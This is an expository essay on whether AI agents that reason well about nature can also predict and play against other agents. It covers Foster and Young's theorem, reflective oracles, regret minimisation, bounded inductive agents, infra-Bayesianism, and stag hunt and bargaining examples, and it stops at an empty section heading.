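Foster and Young proved a theorem for some games that covers every learning rule based on observed actions, so in those games neither choosing different priors nor dropping Bayesian learning gets around Nachbar's result. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to every action, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Each player knows only its own payoffs. The players then repeat this game forever,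 always choosing what is best given their forecasts and giving less weight to later rounds.

Foster and Young prove that if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. They count a player as having learned to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the other's true probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

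The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose Odd has been alternating between heads and tails, and Even expects tails next. Then Even is certain to show tails. If Odd is a good forecaster, it foresees this and shows heads, so Even's forecast was bad. Both forecasts can be good only if the players randomise, and a rational player randomises only when its two actions are exactly equally good.

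The random payoffs prevent such ties. Suppose Even's payoff for matching on heads is 1 + x instead of 1, where x is the small random amount, and the other payoffs are unchanged. If Even expects heads with probability q, heads is worth (2 + x)q − 1 and tails is worth 1 − 2q. These are equal only if q = 2/(4 + x). Even's forecast depends on the history so far, and there are only finitely many histories of any given length. If x is drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that any of these forecasts produces a tie is therefore zero. Even always has a strict preference, so it never randomises and cannot be part of a pair that predict each other well.

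Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might follow complicated conditional policies that are predictable without randomising. Foster and Young show that accurate forecasts would rule this out. The game is almost zero-sum, so if both players forecast well, neither can expect a total payoff much above zero. If one of them were nearly certain to take a particular action, the other could exceed that limit by winning that round and then choosing between actions with equal probability for ever. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, and the payoffs that would make them willing to do so have probability zero.

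The theorem covers a narrow class of games, those like matching pennies, in which a player loses by being predictable. Foster and Young extend it to any finite game by adding normally distributed noise to the payoffs, but this works only because unbounded noise has some chance, possibly tiny, of turning the game into one like matching pennies. A player who fails to predict an opponent also doesn't necessarily earn little. In matching pennies, a player who stops forecasting and picks heads or tails with equal probability still averages about zero against anyone.

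### An oracle for programs that call it

One computer program can predict another by running it, but if Even's program runs Odd's and Odd's runs Even's, neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a character tries to guess which of two cups is poisoned by thinking about what his opponent expects him to think.

Leike and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem by letting all the players consult a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that Fallenstein and Taylor had introduced with Paul Christiano in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether some program T, given some input x, would output 1 with a probability greater than p. T may flip coins, and it may also consult the oracle. The answers must follow two rules:

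- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random. If T always produces an output, the only such case is when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. An oracle that always answered no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is less than one half, 1 − r is more than one half, so the first rule requires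 r to be 1. If r is more than one half, 1 − r is less than one half, so the second rule requires r to be 0. Only r = ½ is consistent. The same reasoning leads to the even mix in matching pennies.

The oracle also lets an agent find its best action when its opponents use the oracle too. Suppose heads and tails have expected values V(H) and V(T), both between 0 and 1. The agent can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(H) − V(T) + 1)/2, which is more than one half exactly when heads is better. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if no. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, so the agent can randomise in exactly the cases where an equilibrium may require it.

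Leike and colleagues' class consists of every policy that a randomized program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every policy that an ordinary computer could follow. It also includes the Bayes-optimal policies, which are the best responses to mixtures over the class, for every prior that a program can approximate from below. An agent can therefore put all of these policies on its list and know that the list includes other agents doing the same.

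No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can make successive guesses at each answer that converge to the right one, although nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any given time. Their program draws up a table of rough answers to the first k questions and checks it for consistency by running the relevant programs for k steps. It then tries to extend the table to more questions at greater precision, and backtracks when it can't. The answers converge because the program revises each part of the table only finitely often.

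### Players who don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the players know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues also consider agents that must learn the rules and may even have to learn that other agents exist. In this setting, a Bayes-optimal agent can fail even if it has a grain of truth.

Their example is again matching pennies. Even repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds and Odd wins one third. Even could easily do better by showing heads every time, and Odd could do so by learning the sequence and always showing the opposite face. But each has a *dogmatic* prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its current policy will lead to zero reward forever. As long as an agent is earning some reward, it considers experimenting too risky, so it never gets the evidence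 that would correct its beliefs, and the pair never approaches equilibrium.

This failure can occur without another agent. Someone with a dogmatic prior about chemistry could avoid every informative experiment for the same reason. It is a general exploration problem that also affects games, whereas Nachbar's problem arises because each player is predicting the other.

*Thompson sampling* deals with this problem by making an agent explore. The agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, then, for a period long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, acts as if that hypothesis were true. It therefore sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, and may discover that the feared disaster doesn't happen. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over their class, then in any computable multi-agent environment,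 and for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time.

The guarantee compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent whose exploration has led to a permanent disaster can therefore satisfy it, because no policy would do better from there. The agents also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes.

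### A proof for Bayesian players, and what it assumes

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. They construct a single belief about an unknown opponent that is itself a policy in the class. For each policy in the class, this belief gives every course of action at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it. If all players in a computable repeated game start with this belief about each opponent and play best responses, Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds, and play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come close to playing heads and tails with equal probability, without being instructed to randomise.

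Wyeth and colleagues also explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Their class lacks the third property on Nachbar's list, because it contains a policy that in round t queries the oracle for the t-th program's action and then does the opposite. No deterministic policy in the class can keep choosing actions that this policy might take. Foster and Young's argument fails because the payoffs must be computable, so they can't be shifted by an arbitrary real number drawn at random. The oracle also affects the exact values of the players' mixtures, because it determines the behaviour assigned to programs that never produce an output, and this makes exact ties possible.

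Assuming computable payoffs seems reasonable for an AI system, because it runs on a computer. A stronger assumption is that all players consult the *same* oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and each makes the players' beliefs about one another consistent in a different way. Players who share an oracle have in effect agreed in advance on how to resolve their mutual guessing, and no player could have worked out that agreement alone. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared-oracle assumption critical and admit that it is hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

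### Agents that predict themselves

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved AI systems' mathematics and programming, but standard versions adjust a policy to do better on past experience. Meulemans and colleagues argue that past experience is a poor guide when the other agents are learning too. In their view, an agent should instead predict how the others will change, which requires predicting what they will come to believe about the agent itself.

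Their agents therefore make predictions about whole *universes*, which contain the agent as well as its surroundings. They forecast their own actions along with everything else, which Levi thought a deliberating agent should not do. An agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about how others will behave. Two AI systems that were built from the same model, or that independently found the same solution to a problem, are likely to behave similarly in similar situations. If one of them sees itself leaning towards cooperation, it has some reason to expect the same of the other.

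The probability that another player will make the same choice as an agent can change what the agent chooses. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s, for defecting. The agent should cooperate if s is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent facing an exact copy of itself would cooperate, although the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game is for both to defect.

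Not everyone accepts this reasoning. It follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. *Causal decision theory* considers only an action's effects, and since neither player's choice causes the other's, it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, so their results describe how evidential agents behave but cannot by themselves establish which kind of agent is rational.

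They prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response given that agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to the others'. This conclusion is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be false. Under additional conditions, play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents respond to the actual similarities between them.

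Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by proving that a predictor they call the Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This alternative to the reflective oracle can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its prior covers all computable universes and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents tends to have a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the first agent's program can be reused for the second. An agent with this prior therefore expects others to resemble it. That expectation could help two copies of one AI system predict each other, but it might mislead a system whose counterpart was trained very differently.

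### Equals and unequals

The players in Nachbar's work, and in Foster and Young's, can observe each other indefinitely and have no limit on computation. They still lack a consistent set of beliefs about each other, and neither can get one by becoming cleverer, because the other may become cleverer too. Someone who expects general ability to bring multi-agent competence therefore cannot assume that enough skill at predicting nature will make other agents predictable.

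The theorems, however, apply as much to a skilled negotiator as to a skilled physicist, because no amount of social skill lets two players predict each other in a game where this is impossible. They therefore do not show that an AI could be good at science and bad at games. Showing that would require finding games in which other agents succeed and the AI does not.

A very capable agent may also do well against weaker ones. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. An agent that can consider every policy a simpler opponent might follow has a grain of truth about that opponent, even if the opponent has none about the agent. For this reason, an AI might predict people well if it is far more capable than they are, yet still have trouble predicting another AI at its own level. It would help if the two AIs shared something, such as an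 oracle, a culture or a training process, but neither controls whether they do.

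## Reasoning about environments more complex than the agent

Two equally capable agents may be unable to predict each other exactly. But no agent can exactly predict a thunderstorm or a national economy either, and capable agents still deal sensibly with both. Perhaps an agent that acts well on imperfect knowledge will also act well among agents it cannot fully predict, without treating them as a special case.

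The full argument runs as follows:

1. The world is more complex than any agent in it, so all the agent's exact models of the world are false.
2. A capable general agent must choose well anyway.
3. Another agent of equal complexity is one more environment that the agent cannot model exactly.
4. So the ability that makes an agent capable in general also makes it good at games.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made the third claim on AXRP. She argued that if other agents can predict Even, Even cannot fully predict them, because each side could then do the opposite of what the other expected. The true environment is therefore missing from Even's hypotheses. Kosoy regards this as a special case of living in a world too complex to describe.

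Kadane and Larkey claimed only that games call for no extra kind of rationality. This argument is about ability, so if it is sound, it supports the prediction that AI systems will become good at negotiation if they become very good at science.

### Worlds bigger than the agent

The reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the first premise its usual name, the *big world hypothesis*, in 2024. In a passage quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture, they wrote that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is massively more complex than any agent, and that this is obvious "because the world contains many other agents". On this view, other agents are a large part of why the world is too big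 to model.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more general reason. An agent that is part of the world must be smaller than the world, so it has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

The premise is a little too strong. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, but be unable to work out most of their consequences. The argument needs only the weaker claim that such an agent can't use its true model to make exact predictions.

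In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically. Their worlds resemble Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can run any computer program, so a finite patch can be an agent, with some cells receiving input, some storing memory and some producing output. They prove that the patch's size limits the agent, however large the patch is.

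They also show that an agent in such a world does worse if it ever stops learning, but this depends on the goal they give it, which they call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that becomes ever more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. An agent whose only goal was to keep a lamp lit might be able to stop learning quite early. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) instead treats endless learning as a design requirement, and proposes test environments in which the best finite agent never stops learning and the returns to extra capacity never diminish.

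*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples of the harm a false model can do. Both use the forecaster from the previous section, which believes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from past flips. In the first, the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and the forecast settles at one half. This misses the pattern, but it is the best forecast a believer in fixed biases can make. In the second, the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds or more to the face that just came up, which then doesn't appear at all in the next run. Its forecasts never settle down, even though nobody is trying to fool it.

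A capable agent therefore needs a way of choosing actions that works tolerably well even when all its models are wrong. The Edinburgh lecture describes a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues about a small agent that learns by estimating the long-run reward of each action. The theorem limits how far this agent can fall short of the best unlimited agent, and the limit depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. An agent can therefore choose reasonably well in a world too complex for it to model accurately. Whether a method that achieves this also works in games depends on the method.

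### Regret minimisation

Suppose a learner who knows nothing about chess can ask ten people for advice before every move, and one of them is a grandmaster. Caspar Oesterheld explained on AXRP that a sensible learner should eventually do at least about as well as if it had always followed the grandmaster's advice. It can do this without a true model of chess.

*Regret* makes this standard precise. Let r_t be the reward the agent earns in round t, and let r_t(e) be the reward it would have earned by following adviser e. After T rounds its regret is

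R_T = max_e Σ r_t(e) − Σ r_t

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. A *regret minimiser* is an agent whose average regret per round, R_T/T, falls to zero (or below) as T grows. The advisers can be people, computer programs or simple rules such as "always show heads".

A typical algorithm gives each adviser a weight and picks one at random each round, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then raises the weights of advisers whose advice would have led to high rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can see the reward each of N advisers' advice would have brought, a well-tuned version keeps expected regret over T rounds below √(T ln N / 2). With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34 in total, or 0.034 per round. It holds even if an opponent chooses the rewards to hurt the agent, so the agent needs no grain of truth.

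The random choice is essential. Suppose an environment predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts a dollar in the other one. An agent that doesn't randomise never gets a dollar. Yet one of the boxes held the dollar in at least half the rounds, so always opening that box would apparently have earned at least 50 cents per round. If the agent instead tosses a coin that the environment cannot predict, it earns 50 cents per round on average and its average regret goes to zero.

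The same algorithm can play games by treating each available action as an adviser. If two regret minimisers play each other for long enough, neither could have earned noticeably more per round by sticking to one action while the other's moves stayed the same. The frequencies of their joint actions therefore approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are probability distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action. This set includes every Nash equilibrium and many other distributions. Play need not settle on any one of them, and Oesterheld notes that regret minimisers sometimes fail to converge.

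When two regret minimisers play matching pennies, both average about zero in the long run, which is the most either can guarantee. In the game where two friends want to meet, neither has any regret if they always meet at the café, always meet at the museum, or alternate between the two. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, cooperating always earns at least 1 less than defecting against the same move, so the share of rounds in which two regret minimisers cooperate must shrink towards zero.

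### The two boxes

Oesterheld thinks that regret is the wrong standard when the environment predicts the agent, and he gave an example on the AXRP podcast. An agent chooses between a left box and a right box. Before it chooses, the environment runs the agent's program to find the probability that it will pick the left box. The environment puts $1 million in each box for every 1 per cent of that probability, then adds $1 to the right box.

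Both boxes therefore contain 100p million dollars, and the right box contains $1 more. The agent's expected reward, in dollars, is

100,000,000p + (1 − p)

An agent that always picks left has p = 1 and earns $100 million per round, while one that always picks right has p = 0 and earns $1.

With the contents of the boxes held fixed, the better choice is always the right box, which earns 100,000,000p + 1 dollars. Subtracting the agent's expected reward gives a regret of p dollars per round. The agent that earns $100 million therefore has a regret of $1 per round, while the agent that earns $1 has none. A regret minimiser must drive its average p to zero, so it learns to pick the right box almost always and gives up nearly all the money.

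The formula goes wrong because it calculates what another choice would have earned if the boxes had contained the same amounts, but an agent more inclined to pick right would have found less money in both boxes. Assuming fixed conditions is sensible when reasoning about the weather, since deciding to carry an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains.

Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. Once the boxes are full, a causal decision theorist would take the right box, because it certainly contains a dollar more. But anyone who could choose the agent's program before the environment filled the boxes would want the agent to take the left box, because the program determines how much money the boxes contain.

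Oesterheld admits that the example is far-fetched, but he argues that an environment that predicts an agent and responds to the prediction is close to the core of game theory. A decision method can therefore handle enormously complex environments and still fail badly when someone predicts its choices.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard of rationality that applies to agents with limited computing power and does not depend on what reward an untaken option would have yielded. Suppose one option yields a certain reward of 0.6, and the other yields the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π (0 or 1). Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent can do any calculation, so it can only recommend calculating the digit. An agent that cannot do this should presumably treat the digit as a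 coin toss and take the 0.6.

In their theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an action in each round and promises a certain reward for following it. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

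An agent that meets both is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. In the example with π, the hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises 0.6 always keeps its promise. The agent cannot go on rejecting it, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since those estimates must not exceed what the agent earns, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average, which requires taking the certain option almost every time.

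One way to build such an agent is to run an auction. Each hypothesis has some play money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward the agent earns. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and therefore influence. A small allowance gives every hypothesis further chances, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, so bad hypotheses control less and less of what the agent does.

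The auction needs more computing time than the hypotheses, though only slightly more. If the agent were as easy to compute as its hypotheses, one of them could predict its choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis. A BRIA is therefore too complex to appear in its own list of hypotheses, like an embedded agent that cannot hold a full model of itself.

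Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option yields a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and simple hypotheses can identify the option and calculate L, then a BRIA's average reward is at least L in the long run. For an agent that chooses without randomising, the left box contains $100 million whenever it picks left. A hypothesis that recommends left and predicts this amount is correct whenever the agent follows it, so the BRIA learns to pick left almost always.

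The standard also avoids a contradiction that arises for agents that know everything about themselves. Suppose an agent can take either 50 cents or a box that contains a dollar only if the agent's program takes the 50 cents. If the agent knew it would take the 50 cents, it would prefer the box, and if it knew it would take the box, it would prefer the 50 cents. A BRIA finds the box empty whenever it takes the box, so it learns to take the 50 cents. The box's contents when the BRIA takes the 50 cents are irrelevant.

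The result for games is much weaker. When two BRIAs play each other repeatedly, each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for almost any pattern of joint play, some pair of BRIAs will converge to it, provided each player earns more than it could guarantee with a single fixed action. Conversely, no BRIA earns less than that guarantee in the long run.

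In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of 1. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost always and earn about 3 each, but they can also end up defecting almost always. If a BRIA plays an exact copy of itself, it learns to cooperate, because whenever it defects, so does the copy. Oesterheld told AXRP that in his experiments such agents generally learned to defect, though the agents used simple hypotheses that did not try to coordinate across the two agents. He did not know whether cooperation would emerge without carefully matching the two auctions.

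The guarantee is even weaker in matching pennies. A player who always shows the same face can lose every round, so a fixed action guarantees only −1, the worst possible payoff. The theorem therefore allows a pair of BRIAs in which Odd loses nine rounds out of ten forever, although it could have averaged zero by tossing a coin that Even couldn't predict. Odd doesn't discover its mistake because Even can play the most damaging reply whenever Odd tests an alternative, so every hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff appears to be wrong.

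### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a third approach, *infra-Bayesianism*. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible event. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a *convex* set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. For a coin toss, the set might contain every distribution in which the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45.

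A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless string of zeros and ones in which every second digit is zero and the others follow no computable rule. No computable distribution describes the whole string correctly, but the set of all distributions in which every second digit is zero includes the true one. The agent starts with a prior over many such sets. If the real world belongs to one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it, even though it never learns the rest.

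An action's expected payoff usually varies across the distributions in a set, so the agent scores each action by its lowest expected payoff and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose that in matching pennies, Even knows only that Odd shows heads with a probability of at least 60 per cent in every round. Showing heads then earns Even at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of a penny per round on average, however complicated the reasoning behind Odd's choices.

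*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares the two kinds of agent in a betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and how its opponent would bet on each question, and it chooses which question to ask. The opponent can then bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

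Bob is an ordinary Bayesian, so he gives either yes or no a probability of at least one half. Betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, or 5 cents, so he bets. But if Bob would get either of the two possible questions wrong, Omega asks him one he would get wrong. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right about both, which happens a quarter of the time. His true expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

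Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian whose set of distributions includes every way Omega might choose the question. For any pair of answers she plans, the set contains a distribution in which Omega picks the question she would get wrong, so her worst case is the same 47.5-cent loss. Refusing earns zero in every case, so she refuses. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. She would then earn 5 cents even in the worst case, so she should bet.

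Worst-case choice suits zero-sum games because the opponent wants to hurt the agent. In matching pennies, for example, it leads an Even player who knows nothing about Odd to the equilibrium policy of playing heads and tails with equal probability.

The rule works less well when the players have interests in common. Suppose that each friend gets 2 from meeting at their favourite place, 1 from meeting at the other's and 0 if they don't meet, and that neither has any idea where the other will go. If the first friend, who prefers the café, goes there with probability p, their expected payoff is 2p if the second goes to the café and 1 − p if the second goes to the museum. To maximise the worst case, the first friend makes these equal by choosing p = 1/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. The second friend likewise goes to the museum with probability 1/3. They meet only four times in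 nine and average 2/3 each, although meeting at either place would give each of them at least 1. If they played repeatedly, they could learn each other's habits and do better, but for a first meeting the rule makes each friend plan much as they would against an opponent.

Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism also solves at least a large class of problems in which something predicts the agent. In one of these, a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. An agent disposed to pay gains $499,950 on average, but after heads, agents that follow the classical theories consider only the request for money and refuse. Kosoy thinks the same mathematics lets an agent handle both these problems and parts of the world it cannot describe, which is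 the kind of link the central argument needs.

### Does complexity make other agents like the weather?

All three approaches apply to games without a special module for other agents. This supports the argument because it shows that one general decision method can cover both nature and games. But the methods' guarantees in games are often weak, and success in one kind of environment does not ensure success in the other.

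The third premise treats another agent like any other environment too complex to model. The weather is also too complex to model, but it doesn't respond to a forecaster's reasoning. Even a living environment may respond only to an agent's actions. For example, bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because doctors use it, whatever their reasons for prescribing it.

MIRI illustrates the opposite case with a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, so any map they see will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to the grain-of-truth problem. Assuming that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses is at worst unrealistic in ordinary learning, but in games the assumption can be self-contradictory.

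A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that complexity is what makes learning hard. In one example, an unknown function takes in a network of points, some of them joined by lines, and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are impractical to calculate for large networks. But the learner can identify the function with one question, by submitting a network of 100 points that are all joined to each other. The answer will be 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied on the page that such examples are contrived, and that any set of hypotheses an agent could feasibly learn from would still leave out the real universe. This defends the first premise, but the reader's point still counts against the third, because two environments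 can both be too complex to simulate and yet differ greatly in how hard it is to act well in them.

A defender could define generality to include handling environments that respond to the agent's reasoning, but this, like weighting environments differently, changes only which agents count as general. It doesn't show that an agent good at science must also do well against agents that predict it, and the example of the two boxes shows that, at least in theory, it need not. A regret minimiser could learn very well in a laboratory, where its inclinations don't affect the results, and still learn to take the dollar.

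### Competence from rules of thumb

The second premise is that a capable agent must choose well without exact models, but it leaves the method open. An experienced chemist copes with reactions too complex to simulate by knowing which solvents to try, which results to distrust and when to repeat a measurement. An AI could have thousands of such rules for science and hardly any for bargaining. It would then satisfy the second premise in every scientific field but have little to guide it on when to reject an offer.

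Sutton's own account strengthens this objection. He told Sequoia Capital that the world is so big that an agent's approximations will be severe, and that the agent should tune them to the part of the world it is in. An agent that operates only in a laboratory should therefore have good approximations of laboratories and poor ones of negotiators.

But Sutton also thinks, for the same reason, that agents should never stop learning. An agent that learns quickly could replace its poor approximations soon after it starts negotiating. This version of the argument supports the weaker conclusion that a generally capable agent can *become* good at games if it gets enough practice.

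*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) offers some evidence against the picture of an agent with only unconnected rules. It shows how to recover a model of the world from an agent's policy and goals, which suggests that a sufficiently general agent has in some sense learned such a model. This would help an agent in games if the model covered other agents, but an agent that has learned to pursue many goals in chemistry needs only a model of chemistry.

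### One negotiation is not a limit

The guarantees for regret minimisers and BRIAs concern long-run averages, but a treaty or a company merger may be negotiated only once. For a single round with ten advisers, the regret bound √(T ln N / 2) is about 1.07. This bound guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret in one round therefore can't exceed 1.

A BRIA can take far longer to learn. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a suitable allowance, in which hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) units of play money in round n. Suppose that the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and bids 0.5, while the tenth has a plan that would earn 0.6. The tenth cannot win the auction until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds, or roughly 100 trillion years at one round per second. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this schedule to make a proof work.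 A faster one is easy to design, but it would use more early rounds testing bad hypotheses. As Oesterheld explained on AXRP, a BRIA must also occasionally follow advice that has failed before, in case the failures were bad luck, which may be acceptable in a low-stakes experiment but could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis.

Worst-case choice does better here because its guarantee can apply from the first round. If Ingrid's set contains the truth, refusing Omega's bet protects her immediately. But a set wide enough to include everything a stranger might do often gives a poor worst case, as it did for the two friends. Narrowing the set safely requires some knowledge of how such strangers behave.

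Scientists also make one-off decisions, such as launching a space probe, but they can often prepare with cheap trials because a test engine behaves the same way whether or not a launch depends on it. A negotiator can rehearse with colleagues, but the real counterpart may behave differently when something is at stake, and may draw conclusions about the negotiator from every offer.

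## Why agents that reason well can still reach bad outcomes together

An AI could overcome every difficulty described so far and still do badly in a game. It could forecast the other agents correctly, play a best response every time, and still reach a result that everyone involved dislikes, because an equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. Researchers who expect some generally capable agents to lack multi-agent competence usually start from this fact.

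### Two hunters and a stag

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give the game these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

If both hunt stag, neither wants to switch, because a hare is worth less than a share of the stag. If both hunt hare, neither wants to switch either, because going after the stag alone would lower a hunter's payoff from 0 to −1.2. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, although both hunters prefer the first. In the second, each hunter predicts the other correctly and chooses the best response, so a cleverer hunter in the same position would also hunt hare.

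This outcome doesn't require bad luck. A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p expects p − 1.2(1 − p) = 2.2p − 1.2 from joining in, which is positive only if p is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Two strangers who each set p at 50 per cent will therefore both hunt hare. If they meet again, each will have evidence that the other hunts hare.

### Two companies and ten million

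Unlike the hunters, who agree on which outcome is best, the players in a *demand game* want different agreements. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can earn 10 million by combining their patents. Each can instead walk away and license its own patent elsewhere, which would bring Alder 3 million and Birch 1 million. A company that stays gives up its outside offer and sends a sealed demand to a notary. If the two demands add up to 10 million or less, each company gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. A company that stays also gets nothing if the other has walked away. The table shows a few of the options, with payoffs in millions and Alder's first.

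| | Birch demands 4 | Birch demands 5 | Birch walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Alder demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Alder walks away** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |

Every full division of the money that gives Alder at least 3 million and Birch at least 1 million is an equilibrium, including 5–5 and 6–4. There are seven such divisions in whole millions. Both companies walking away is also an equilibrium, because a demand is worthless once the other side has left. They then get 4 million in total instead of the possible 10, even though each is making its best response to the other.

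The companies can also fail without being in equilibrium. Birch may think equal shares are the obvious choice, while Alder may think each company should gain equally from the deal. Together they earn 6 million more than they would apart, so an equal gain gives each 3 million on top of its alternative, or 6 million for Alder and 4 million for Birch. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Birch will demand 4 and a 10 per cent chance that it will demand 5. Demanding 6 then earns Alder 5.4 on average, while demanding 5 earns only 5. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Alder will demand 5 and a 10 per cent chance that it will demand 6. Demanding 5 then earns Birch 4.5 on average, while demanding 4 earns only 4. So Alder demands 6, Birch demands 5, and both get nothing.

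Each company's forecast was wrong but reasonable, because the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium a company should expect. This is a problem of equilibrium selection.

### Why ordinary training may not help

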